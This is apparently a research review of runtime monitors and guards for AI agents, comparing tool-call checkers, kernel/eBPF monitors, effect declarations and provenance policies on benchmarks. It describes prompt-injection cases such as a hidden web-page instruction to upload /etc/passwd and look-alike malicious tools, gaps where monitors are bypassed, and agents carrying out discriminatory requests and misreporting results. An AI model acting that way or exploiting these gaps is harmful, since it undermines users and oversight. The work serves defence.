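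The values of content arguments can matter too, since an event's description can disclose as much as an email. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that inspects all the arguments. The agent first submits a plan listing its intended calls, the permissions they need and the kinds of change they make. Nine fixed rules test properties of the plan, such as whether it deletes data irreversibly or exceeds a budget. A separate inspector searches the arguments for passwords and other credentials, sensitive file paths and database fields, and suspicious web addresses. NEXUS then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user, or returns it to the agent for revision.

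The reported gain from inspecting arguments is large. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 128 artificial plans, 19 of which involved access to sensitive data. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged plans that are unsafe with the share of unsafe plans that are flagged. For the 19 sensitive plans, F1 was 0.273 with the rules alone and 1.000, a perfect score, with NEXUS. Since all 19 plans are unsafe, these scores mean the rules caught three of them and NEXUS caught all 19.

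This result conflicts with others in the same paper. If the rules caught only three of the 19 plans, they missed 16. But Hossain and colleagues also report that the rules alone caught 94.2% of all 103 unsafe plans, so they missed only six in the whole test. Both monitors also reportedly flagged the same plans and had an overall F1 of 0.949. These figures can't all describe the same pair of monitors on the same plans, so the jump to 1.000 is weak evidence for the size of the benefit. The plans also came from nine templates that the researchers wrote, and they regard scores on such data as upper bounds.

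Checking a tool call's arguments probably helps in some cases. Reading a lunch menu and reading a file of stored passwords can be calls to the same tool that differ only in the path, so a rule about the tool alone can't separate them. Hossain and colleagues give a similar example from R-Judge, a collection of recorded agent runs. A user wanted a guest to have access to a smart lock between two and three in the afternoon, but the agent granted access with the argument `permanent: true`. The researchers added a rule that asks the user to confirm such arguments, which raised F1 on the smart-home cases from 0.462 to 0.518.

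An argument's value doesn't always reveal the mistake. In another R-Judge case, an agent searched for someone called Jason and emailed the wrong one. The address was valid and the call looked normal, so a checker would have needed the search results to notice that several people matched. Patterns can also cause false alarms. NEXUS's inspector flagged a harmless plan because the path to a log of temporary files resembled a sensitive one.

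NEXUS was little better than chance when the harm lay in the purpose of the calls. AgentHarm, another benchmark, pairs 176 harmful tasks with 176 harmless ones that often use the same tools. Hossain and colleagues gave NEXUS the tools for each task but not the text of the request. It flagged about 124 of the harmful tasks and, going by the reported precision, about 120 of the harmless ones. The version with rules alone got the same score. Hossain and colleagues conclude that no monitor of plans can separate two tasks with the same plan, and that telling them apart requires access to the request.

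Some of the missing information is in earlier calls. In one of Hossain and colleagues' test conversations, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it and then sends the contents to an outside service. The final call breaks no rule on its own. Across 95 unsafe conversations, NEXUS caught none of the decisive steps when it judged each turn separately. It caught all of them when it kept a record of the sensitive data, permissions, costs and blocked attempts from earlier turns, and it flagged none of the 25 harmless conversations. The researchers wrote these conversations themselves, so the perfect score mainly shows that the record contains the information required to apply the rules.

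### Tools that do more than they describe

A checker can be wrong about what a tool does even when it has access to every argument and every earlier call, because the developer who described the tool may have made a mistake or may be the attacker. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

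Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested how much it helps to examine what tools really do. They collected eight benign tools and eight malicious variants based on real open-source software. The malicious variants still did their advertised jobs and kept their original descriptions. One converted PDF files to text, for instance, and also sent the contents of the documents to an outside party. A set of logical rules then decided whether to reject each tool, with more evidence at each stage:

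| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Benign tools rejected (of 8) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| + system calls during a run | 5 | 0 | 81% |
| + effects observed in a test environment | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| + analysis of the source code | 7 | 2 | 81% |

The rules could not separate the two groups by their descriptions. The test environment, which replaced outside services with imitations, revealed effects such as requests to undeclared addresses and changes to remote data. ToolGuardian compared these effects with the description and recorded any mismatch as a fact that the rules could use. But a test run can miss malicious behaviour that occurs only with a particular input. Source analysis can find such behaviour, although it can also flag code that never runs.

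Adding evidence from source code led to the rejection of one more malicious tool, but also of two benign ones. One of the benign tools let an agent control a computer's command line. According to its source code, it could run other programs, execute code and capture the screen, all of which an administrator may legitimately need. Ravindran and Deochake call the rejection defensible under a cautious policy but count it as an error. A stricter decision procedure, which added up risk scores, rejected all eight malicious tools and five of the eight benign ones.

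These figures understate the burden on users, because they count a tool as accepted even if the rules admitted it only with restrictions. The logical rules didn't admit any benign tool without restrictions at any stage. The test had only 16 tools, so a difference of one or two between stages could easily be chance.

Ravindran and Deochake gave the same evidence to the logical rules, the risk scores and a language model. Each was right half the time with descriptions alone and 88% of the time with observed effects. At these two stages, the evidence affected accuracy more than the choice of decision method did.

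Examining tools one by one can't reveal every danger, because two tools that each work as described can be unsafe together. In one of Ravindran and Deochake's cases, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, an outside software development service. Either step may be fine alone, but together they can send the records out of the company. When the researchers removed the rules about such combinations from the risk-score procedure, it still gave the correct result in all 12 single-call cases but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step cases. As with NEXUS, the same team designed the cases and the rules.

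### Where the call is enough

The gap is especially wide for tools that accept whole commands, because one tool name covers almost anything a computer can do. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) studied 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands and found that, for each kind of file operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that targeted it failed to block it fully. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five security advisories from October 2026 about coding tools whose checks did not cover what then ran. In two cases the tool misread a command, in two it did not ask for approval, and in one it passed on an unchecked value.

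A refund tool that takes only an order number and an amount leaves much less uncertainty about what a call will do. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes ScopeGate, a checker for such tools that tests both the choice of tool and the values in the call. It blocks any tool that isn't on its list, and then any account, customer or destination that isn't on the list for that argument. For payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary finite number within the permitted range.

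The last test shows that even a simple limit needs care. In many programming languages, checking whether the special value NaN ("not a number") is greater than any other value returns false, so a rule that blocks refunds greater than 500 dollars would let NaN through. ScopeGate instead requires proof that the amount is within the range, and blocks the call if there is any error. It also requires a trusted identifier for each payment, so the agent can't make the same payment twice by repeating a call.

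With these precautions, the rule can be exact, as long as the tool does only what its arguments specify. *Agenra* makes this condition explicit by having each tool declare its effects. Its email tool declares that it sends a message to the address in `recipient`, so the monitor can check that address and count the message against a limit. If the agent enters the same address twice, the monitor counts two messages. The monitor also rejects any call with an argument the tool hasn't declared.

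Call-level rules run quickly and are as easy to audit as other explicit rules. NEXUS took a median of 0.205 milliseconds per decision on one processor core, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, took about 1,200 milliseconds as a judge. GPT-4o was more accurate, with an F1 of 0.956 against 0.881 on 200 plans that the researchers designed without reference to NEXUS's rules. For a payment limit, though, a model adds little, because the call contains the amount and the rule only has to compare it with the limit.

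## What does a monitor miss when it reads only system events?

A monitor that checks tool calls can miss what a tool does after the call begins. A monitor in the operating system can record those later steps, because a program must go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. But it records activity involving files, processes and connections, while many policies depend on why the agent used them and on whose behalf.

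### What the operating system records

Recent Linux monitors of this kind mostly use eBPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel. An administrator attaches a program to an event, such as the start of a process, and the kernel runs the program whenever that event occurs. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to track when a process copies itself, loads a new program, exits, or reads, writes or renames a file.

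Agent-Warden also tracks the agent's influence by marking processes and files. A marked process passes the mark to every process it starts and every file it writes, and a marked file passes it to every process that reads it. In a controlled test, this method reconstructed a chain of influence from one process to another through a file. The agent software's own log didn't contain the chain.

The logs of an agent's software include only the events that its developers chose to report. A script may run for a few milliseconds and exit, or detach itself from the session that started it, without appearing in them. The kernel still handles the script's requests, and the agent can't alter the kernel's record without gaining kernel privileges. Cui and colleagues therefore have to trust the kernel, the eBPF system and the program that loads the monitor, but not the agent's software.

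*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that eBPF monitors attach to one particular process, so covering every process takes some care. The researchers had to extend their monitor to the processes that the agent started and to commands for Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to enforce rules in the kernel. In some test cases, the agent broke a rule through an ordinary tool call. In others, it ran a harmless-looking program that contained the forbidden step. Three checkers that worked on tool calls handled almost none of these hidden violations correctly, whereas their system's kernel rules caught many of them.

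### The same events with and without permission

Suppose an agent looks after a company's server. On Monday, an administrator asks it to back up `customers.csv` to the company's account with a storage provider. On Tuesday, the agent reads a web page where an attacker has planted instructions and uploads the same file to the attacker's account with the same provider.

| | Authorised backup | Unauthorised disclosure |
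|---|---|---|
| File read | `customers.csv`, 40 MB | `customers.csv`, 40 MB |
| Connection | The storage provider's server | The storage provider's server |
| Data sent | 40 MB, encrypted | 40 MB, encrypted |
| Account (not in the record) | The company's | The attacker's |
| Source of the instruction (not in the record) | The administrator | A web page |

A monitor of system events receives only the first three rows, which are identical for both uploads. A monitor that could read the upload before encryption would also have the account name. But if both uploads went to the same folder, which an outside auditor can open, and the administrator had approved only the first, even the full text of the two uploads would be the same.

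*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis et al., 2026) applies the earlier condition on *v* and *P* to the operating system. It examines attacks on the files where an agent stores its memory, instructions and settings. The agent has to update some of these files in normal use, so an attacker who misleads it can corrupt them through the agent's ordinary permissions. Chen and colleagues tested several ways of protecting a memory file, `MEMORY.md`. Some left other ways to change the file, and those that stopped every change tested also stopped legitimate updates. Detectors that covered many attacks also flagged much of the agent's normal activity, while more selective detectors covered fewer attacks.

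Chen and colleagues conclude that the operating system could record each change and attribute it to the agent, but the agent also makes the legitimate changes, and the mechanisms lacked the context needed to decide which changes to allow. This argument applies only to mechanisms that use the details of the current operation. A monitor that also inspects the file's contents or the user's request has more information.

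### How AgentSight links events to requests

*AgentSight* enlarges the view by recording the agent's conversation with its model alongside the system's events. It works in four steps:

1. It captures the conversation. The network traffic between agent and model is encrypted, so AgentSight places eBPF probes on the functions `SSL_read` and `SSL_write` in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. These functions handle the text before encryption and after decryption. AgentSight then reassembles responses that arrive in pieces.
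2. It captures system events, including the start of programs, the opening of files and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only the events that come from the agent and its descendants.
3. It links the two records with three kinds of evidence. An event may come from a process that descends from the agent, it may follow a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, or its arguments may contain a file name, web address or command from that response.
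4. It gives the combined record to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model returns a written assessment and a confidence score.

In one of the paper's three case studies, a user asked a programming agent to download and build a project. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page where a hidden message said the build required sending `/etc/passwd`, a list of the computer's user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the visit to the web page to the upload, and merged them into 37. Because the record included the agent's stated goal, the second model could compare the agent's actions with that goal. It gave the case a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the goal.

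The other two case studies involved wasted work. In one, an agent kept repeating a web search with the wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the other, six programming agents worked on the same project, and the record of 3,153 events showed them waiting for each other's locked files. The paper doesn't report how often AgentSight misses attacks or raises false alarms, so the case studies show only that it can work.

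AgentSight added only 2.9% on average to Claude Code's running time, with increases of 3.4% for examining a project, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. Each task was timed in only three runs with AgentSight and three without, so normal variation in the model's speed may account for part of the difference.

AgentSight's fourth step isn't deterministic, because it uses a language model to classify events as suspicious or not. The third step uses fixed rules, but these can also produce errors. If an agent schedules a script to run at night, the script's actions fall far outside the time window and may belong to a process that the agent didn't start. An unrelated action can also fall within the window by chance. AgentSight also observes actions without blocking them. In the attack it detected, the record ended with the upload, so the list of accounts had already left the computer.

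### An exact record of the effect

A monitor could record exactly what an action changed, instead of the system events that led to the change. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) did this after the fact. It gave 30 models 108 unethical workplace requests in five languages, with several variants of each request. In 16,822 sessions, the model responded with a tool call that had substantive arguments and could change something. *Lumen-bench* then replayed these calls on a simulated company with job applicants, employees, customers and patient records, restoring the same starting state before each session.

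In one session, the user asked the agent to exclude all single mothers from a selection process. The agent called a tool with the filter `single_mother: true`. In the replay, this call removed exactly eight of the 100 applicants. (The agent had told the user that it had excluded 20, a number it took from simulated feedback.)

A program sorted the replayed sessions into three classes: those in which nothing changed, those in which the only changes were messages or reports to a channel such as the compliance department, and those with any other change. The third class included the removal of the eight applicants, but also ordinary messages. Bonás and colleagues, not the program, inferred from the user's request that the removal was discriminatory. They call purpose "a separate semantic question".

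They also had o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, label each session after reading the request, the agent's reply and its calls:

| Model's label | Sessions | No change | Only reports | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the harmful request | 14,499 | 3,735 | 12 | 10,752 |
| Objected but carried it out | 1,441 | 443 | 3 | 995 |
| Used the tools defensively | 685 | 16 | 99 | 570 |
| Unclear | 197 | 109 | 0 | 88 |

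In 685 defensive sessions, the agent used its tools to warn someone or report the request. Of these, 570 were classed as "other change", as were most of the harmful sessions. A checker that blocked every "other change" would therefore have blocked those 570 defensive sessions too.

Part of this overlap probably comes from the sorting program, which recognised reporting channels by fixed strings such as "compliance" and "legal" in the recipient's name, so it could easily miss a report written in Hindi. The model's labels seem fairly reliable. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese sessions by hand and agreed with the model in 89% of them on whether the action was harmful. The researcher also agreed with the model on all 25 sessions in this sample that it had called defensive.

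A monitor can catch some of these harms without judging an action's purpose. A rule against filtering applicants by `single_mother` would have blocked the call in the example. Filtering by neighbourhood is harder to judge. In the simulated company, applicants' neighbourhoods are linked to their incomes, so this filter can exclude poorer applicants. But a real company might use the same filter to find people who live close to an emergency depot.

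### Permission for an interface and permission for a use

The storage provider in the backup example would also check the agent's credentials before accepting a file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews what such checks can determine. Amazon's cloud lets a company restrict an agent to certain groups of actions, Google's can attach separate credentials to each tool, and Microsoft's gives an agent's software a role with set permissions. These controls determine whether the agent may use an interface, but not whether a particular use belongs to the task someone gave it.

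Surapani and colleagues identify four things that these permissions leave out:

- the task that justifies the call;
- the person who delegated the task, and the limits of that delegation;
- limits that the person stated in ordinary language;
- what the agent read and wrote before the call.

OAuth, a common standard for delegating access, describes permissions with short labels called scopes. A scope such as `email.send` allows an agent to send email but doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task.

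In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was only to read. The finance agent has valid payment credentials, so the payment service accepts its request. The service has correctly identified the caller, but has no information that the instruction came from an email and not from the user.

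This part of the review is based on how the cloud services are designed rather than on tests of them, and the services are changing. For instance, AWS's Dogwood rules can refer to earlier actions in a session, which partly fills the last gap on the list. A company could also issue a separate permission for each task, with a fixed recipient and an expiry time, but someone would still have to translate the user's request into those limits.

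Surapani and colleagues also compare the places where a company can put a check. A check close to the model has more information about the task than one close to the file or service, but it is easier to avoid because software can call a tool by another route. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same trade-off between operating-system sandboxes, which are hard to bypass but lack information about intent, and checks on the agent's requests, which have that information but can't stop a malicious tool from starting other processes.

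### Measured misses and false blocks

There is little evidence on how often system-level monitors make mistakes with agents. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent, some with attacks. They applied the default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, and scored each session by the number of different rules it triggered. A random malicious session had about a 57% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Falco's default rules were designed for servers, which behave differently from agents.

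Detectors trained on agent sessions did much better with the same kind of evidence. The best one scored 0.922 on types of attack absent from the training data, using system calls alone. System events can therefore reveal a lot about an attack, even though the typical malicious session closely resembled the typical harmless one. The differences were mainly in sessions with unusually high activity.

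System events were more useful for some attacks than for others. When a tool secretly copied passwords or keys into a log, the copying never appeared in the agent's conversation, so the average score was 0.976 with system calls but 0.586 with the conversation and list of tools. When an attack manipulated text that the agent retrieved, the scores were 0.703 with system calls and 0.906 with the conversation and tool list.

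A trained detector can also rely on patterns that have nothing to do with an attack. The score of one detector that used both kinds of evidence fell to 0.662 when the researchers switched to a different model and different agent software. They traced the drop to the detector's reliance on the number of temporary files, which the new software often didn't create. The attacks also often involved actions that the harmless sessions lacked, so these scores don't measure how a detector would handle two identical uploads.

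Zheng and colleagues come closer to measuring misses and false blocks. For each of 361 tasks from a safety benchmark, they had a language model write kernel rules from the task's description. Without the rules, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. The rules stopped 78 of these and missed 28. The rules also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without them. Some of the misses involved a harmful chat message or harmful text in a file, which the rules don't inspect. In others, the agent changed data inside a separate service, which the kernel events covered by the rules didn't include.

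In a second test, Zheng and colleagues used 190 recorded action sequences based on rules from real software projects. The kernel rules detected 77.2% of the 114 violations and wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 permitted sequences. The three tool-call checkers detected 34% to 40% of the violations and wrongly intervened in 24 to 28 permitted sequences. Most of the kernel system's wrong interventions came from rules that were too broad. After a language model revised the rules that had missed violations, detection rose to 94.7%, but this was measured on the same cases the model had used for the revision.

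All of these results come from constructed tests, and language models generated or judged much of the material in Zheng and colleagues' second test. There appear to be no published error rates from companies' everyday use of such monitors, so it's hard to predict how much normal work the monitors would interrupt.

### Policies that need no purpose

The kernel can enforce a policy such as "nothing leaves this machine" by refusing every network connection, because the policy doesn't depend on why data is being sent. This blocks both the backup and the disclosure, as the policy requires. Chen and colleagues accept that isolation works when the policy draws a boundary the operating system can recognise, for example around a forbidden server or a protected process.

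Many rules for programming agents may be of this kind. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 software projects and found 1,361 policies, of which 83% concerned something observable on the computer, including the contents of files. Of these, 26.4% needed no further information. One example is "Never push to main directly", which protects the main version of the code. Another 64.2% needed facts about the project, such as which command runs its tests. Only 9.4%, such as "Do not update dependencies without approval", depended on the current task. These figures cover only software projects, and policies about customers' data may depend on the task more often.

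Even a ban on all outgoing data can be impractical. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, the agent has to send it text to work, and that text may include the contents of files. The firewall then has to allow connections to the model's provider, but it may not be able to tell that provider's traffic from other traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested a program that searches company computers for unapproved agents. One version found none of the agents whose provider used a shared content-delivery network, which carries traffic for many services. A firewall that allowed such a network's addresses would probably also let the agent reach other services on it.

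A narrower rule avoids some of this disruption. ActPlane can enforce "Data read from .env must not reach the network", where `.env` is a file that often contains passwords. It labels any process that reads the file, passes the label on to whatever that process influences, and blocks labelled processes from connecting to the network. A process keeps its label even when it later tries to send unrelated data, so the rule can block harmless connections. Zheng and colleagues suggest doing the unrelated work in a fresh process without the label.

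## How can the gap be narrowed?

A designer can narrow the gap by giving the monitor more information, such as a description of each tool's effects, a prediction of the state after the call, or a record of where the data came from. A designer can also restrict the agent's environment so that fewer forbidden effects are possible. Both approaches make the monitor depend on something new being trustworthy, just as kernel monitors ended up depending on the system they monitored.

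### Declaring what tools do

The simplest addition is a statement of each tool's effect in a form that a program can read. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built EffectWorld, a simulated office and shop for training and testing small language models. Every tool in it has one of four effect types, and each type implies a rule for the agent:

| Effect | What the call does | Example | Rule for the agent |
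|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer without touching stored data | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip the call if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data and changes nothing | Find events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed since |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Complete a task | Read the data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email, place an order | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

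The line between the last two types depends on consequences. Technically, sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the sender can't make the recipients forget it.

Each tool also declares a footprint, a pattern for the data it reads and writes. `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, with the identifier taken from the call's arguments, while `find_events` reads `event:*`, meaning every event. If an argument isn't known yet, a wildcard replaces it, so the footprint becomes too broad rather than too narrow. A separate flag records whether a tool is idempotent, meaning that a second identical call changes nothing further. Moving an event to Friday is idempotent, but sending an email isn't, because a second call sends another copy.

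With these declarations, a program can replay a recorded run and check three rules without interpreting any text. Every destructive call must follow a proposal that the user confirmed, the agent must not repeat a write that isn't idempotent, and every write must come after a read of the same data. If an agent changes event 17 after reading only event 12, the program reports a violation because the footprints of the two calls don't overlap. EffectWorld applies the rules to finished runs, but a monitor could apply them before each call. In 498 office tasks, the program found 94 unconfirmed destructive calls by Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

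Training the model on such tasks does not replace a monitor. After training on the office tools, Qwen3-4B almost stopped breaking the rules there. On the shopping tools, which were not in its training, its unconfirmed destructive calls rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych then trained a version with the effects written into the tool descriptions and some of the tools renamed. That version made 19 such calls, but the difference from 24 could be due to chance.

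Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published a different scale in November 2026. They class each call by whether anyone can reverse its effects:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify the user |
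| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or similar | Never act without authorisation |

The defaults are conservative. A tool's base class reflects its broadest effect, and a rule can lower that class only when the arguments have a specific form. If an argument is missing or unexpected, the base class applies. An unknown tool gets R4 unless a trusted description supports a lower class. An administrator can lower a class by recording a reason, but can't lower the class of a disclosure.

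Database queries show why a rule that lowers the class needs care. A query that begins with `SELECT` normally retrieves data, but it can also call a function stored in the database, and that function may delete or change records. The text of `SELECT archive_old_orders()` includes the function's name but not its code, so a rule that classes all `SELECT` queries as R0 could include a query that deletes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore require a rule to describe a narrow form that is known to be safe, not just to check that words such as `DELETE` are absent.

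Some classes depend on a convention. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4, but if a change merely causes a notification, its class depends on whether someone can reverse the change itself. Moving the office assistant's meeting could therefore get a low class, even though the update sent to guests can't be undone. With suggestions from an AI system, Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools in the pair's registry and gave 67 of them a higher class than the registry did and six a lower one. The two sets of ratings agreed on only 75 tools, partly because they were based on different assumptions about who might observe a change.

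A promised recovery can also fail in practice. When Waghmare and Sufi undid an agent's edit by restoring a saved copy of the file, they erased whatever a colleague had written since. A procedure that merged the versions kept the colleague's work if it was in a separate paragraph, and left the file unchanged if the agent and the colleague had edited the same line. In Git, a program for managing versions of code, the documented way to undo a commit lost the record of a merge in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

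To estimate how often users would be interrupted, they applied their rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ²-bench. In 29 runs, they could identify the action that carried out an attack. A simple policy based on whether a call reads or writes would have interrupted the user for 18 of these actions. Their guard would have done so for all 29, because once the agent has read any data, it treats every call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. It caught the other 11 only because it counts visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out.

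Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have interrupted work with 1,904 questions and the simple policy with 1,895. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished under the guard without a question.

A monitor that uses declarations has to trust whoever wrote them. The Model Context Protocol already lets developers mark tools as read-only or destructive, but its specification defines these marks as hints, to be believed only if their source is trusted. The malicious tools in Ravindran and Deochake's tests kept their harmless descriptions. Zhou and Zhang propose fuller declarations, called effect contracts, that list the data a tool may access, the recipients it may send data to and the changes it may make. A monitor blocks harmless actions when a contract lists too much and misses harmful ones when it omits an effect. An update can also make a correct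 contract wrong, for example if the tool starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same.

### Projecting the next state

A declaration describes a tool in general. To judge a particular call, a monitor can combine the declaration with the current state and work out what the call would lead to. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe this as a cycle. Let *s* be the part of the current state that is relevant to the policy, *t* the proposed call, and Δ a function that gives the state after a call.

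1. **Intercept.** The agent proposes *t*, and the monitor holds the call.
2. **Evaluate.** The monitor computes the next state, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), without running the tool, and applies the policy to *s′*.
3. **Commit.** If the policy permits *s′*, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state. Otherwise the monitor discards *s′*, keeps *s* and tells the agent why it blocked the call.

Tracking state can distinguish the two identical uploads that Sistla and colleagues describe. Suppose the state records which files contain confidential data. When the agent overwrites the status report with the server inventory, the monitor marks the report as confidential. The first upload then leads to a permitted state and the second to a forbidden one.

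The state is a simplified model of the computer. For shell commands, Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a few rules to track which files are sensitive. A copy of a file is sensitive if the original is, a combined file is sensitive if either part is, and a redacted file is sensitive only if the original was and the redaction failed. A new file starts out clean or sensitive, depending on the command.

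These rules need to start from facts such as "`a.txt` is sensitive", but a detector of personal data can usually give only a probability that such a fact is true. Each starting fact therefore has a probability, as does the failure of tools such as redaction, while the rules that derive further facts remain exact.

In their example, an agent redacts `a.txt`, combines the result with `b.txt` and wants to send the combined file to a supplier. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the redacted file is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the combined file with probability

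0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the events may be related. In the worst case, redaction fails only when `a.txt` is sensitive and `b.txt` is not. This raises `a.txt`'s risk from 0.09 to 0.1, and the two files' risks add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more would block this one using the worst-case figure, but allow it if it assumed the events were independent. Such dependence is common. For example, if a tool misses a phone number once, running it again on the same file probably won't help.

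Converting each probability to a yes or no at the start can do more damage. Suppose two earlier messages mention a secret project with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, a monitor treats both as harmless, even though the probability that at least one mentions the project may be as high as 0.7.

The computed risk is guaranteed to be at least as high as the worst case consistent with the stated probabilities, however the events are related. Finding the exact worst case requires weighing every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact, so the monitor tracks facts only singly and in pairs. This can overstate the risk and cause the monitor to block safe actions.

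The monitor takes the starting probabilities and the rule for each tool as given, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors in them. An engineer can estimate a failure rate by testing, and 100 trials without a failure would put it below about 3%, with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to documents like those in the test. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't influence the failures, but an attacker who can write text that fools the detector breaks this assumption.

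They tested the method on recorded shell sessions and agent runs. With a risk limit of 50%, it blocked every case whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit and almost no others. The best version that converted probabilities to yes or no early missed 30% of the shell sessions and 5% of the agent runs above the limit. However, the researchers generated the probabilities at random and left out the most complex runs, so the test shows that the approximation is close to the exact calculation, but it doesn't show how many real leaks the method would stop. The average delay was 221 milliseconds for the shell sessions and 303 for the agent runs.

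In longer runs, the worst-case risk can climb towards 100% as the agent combines more files, even if each starting probability is small, and the monitor then blocks everything. The method also needs a rule for every tool in advance, and nobody can write one for scripts that the agent creates as it works.

### Following data to its source

Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE that bases its verdicts on provenance, the record of where data came from. FORGE keeps a graph of everything that happens in a run, including messages, tool calls and their results, with a link from each event to the later events it may have influenced. In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document, and the document contains an attacker's instructions:

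| Event | What happens | Label at the start |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message configures the agent | |
| v1 | The user asks for the summary | |
| v2 | The agent calls `read_file` on the supplier's document | |
| v3 | The document arrives, with the attacker's text in it | Untrusted |
| v4 | The agent calls `read_file` on an internal file | |
| v5 | The internal file's contents arrive | Sensitive |
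| v6 | The agent tries to email someone outside the company | External send |

The policy is in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from a database. A Datalog rule puts its conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. Two rules define what it means for an event *x* to be tainted, or influenced by untrusted input:

`Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).`

`Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).`

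The second rule refers to itself, so taint passes along a chain of any length. Two similar rules pass on a label called `HasSecret`, starting from sensitive input. The last rule blocks an action that has all three features:

`Deny(x) :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).`

When the agent proposes the email, v6, FORGE holds it and derives the verdict. The supplier's document, v3, is tainted because it is untrusted, and the email is tainted because it depends on that document. The email also depends on the internal file, v5, which is sensitive, so `HasSecret(v6)` holds. Because the email is tainted, has a secret and is an external send, `Deny(v6)` follows. FORGE blocks the email and gives the agent the reason. If the agent had read only the supplier's document, `HasSecret(v6)` wouldn't follow, and this rule would allow the same call.

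The links record possible influence because nobody can determine exactly which text affected a model's output. Each message from the model therefore counts as depending on everything before it in the conversation. As with ActPlane's labels, the rule can block harmless actions, such as a later email to the same outsider that says only "See you at ten". A missing link would be worse because it could hide a leak.

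The main test used AgentDojo with an agent based on GPT-4o. In all three of the following configurations, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that AgentDojo provides:

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 14.1% | 83.7% | 5.93 s |
| FORGE with a strict flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 10.18 s |
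| FORGE with a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 7.70 s |

The strict policy, taken from an earlier system called Fides, refuses consequential calls once the agent's context contains untrusted text and restricts who may receive confidential data. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. Both policies ran on the same monitor, so the policy accounts for the 29-percentage-point difference in completed tasks. Even with the better policy, the agent completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks than without a monitor. A simpler defence, in which a model used the user's request to choose which tools to permit, let 3.1% of attacks succeed and kept task completion at 73.4%.

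FORGE didn't lower task completion in tests where the policy was part of the task. On τ²-bench, the average completion rate across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked an action and the agent could try again. The median check took less than a millisecond. Without FORGE, agents in a system that looks for side effects of medicines made 40 queries to a US government database without the required approval. FORGE stopped all such queries without changing any of the 15 correct answers, and the average running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

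FORGE's protection depends on trusting the code that intercepts actions and records influences, the labels on the data, and the policy itself, but not the model. If the agent's code opens a network connection by a route that FORGE doesn't cover, the connection isn't checked. In the AgentDojo test, FORGE didn't cover the agent's final reply to the user, which accounts for the attacks that still had an effect.

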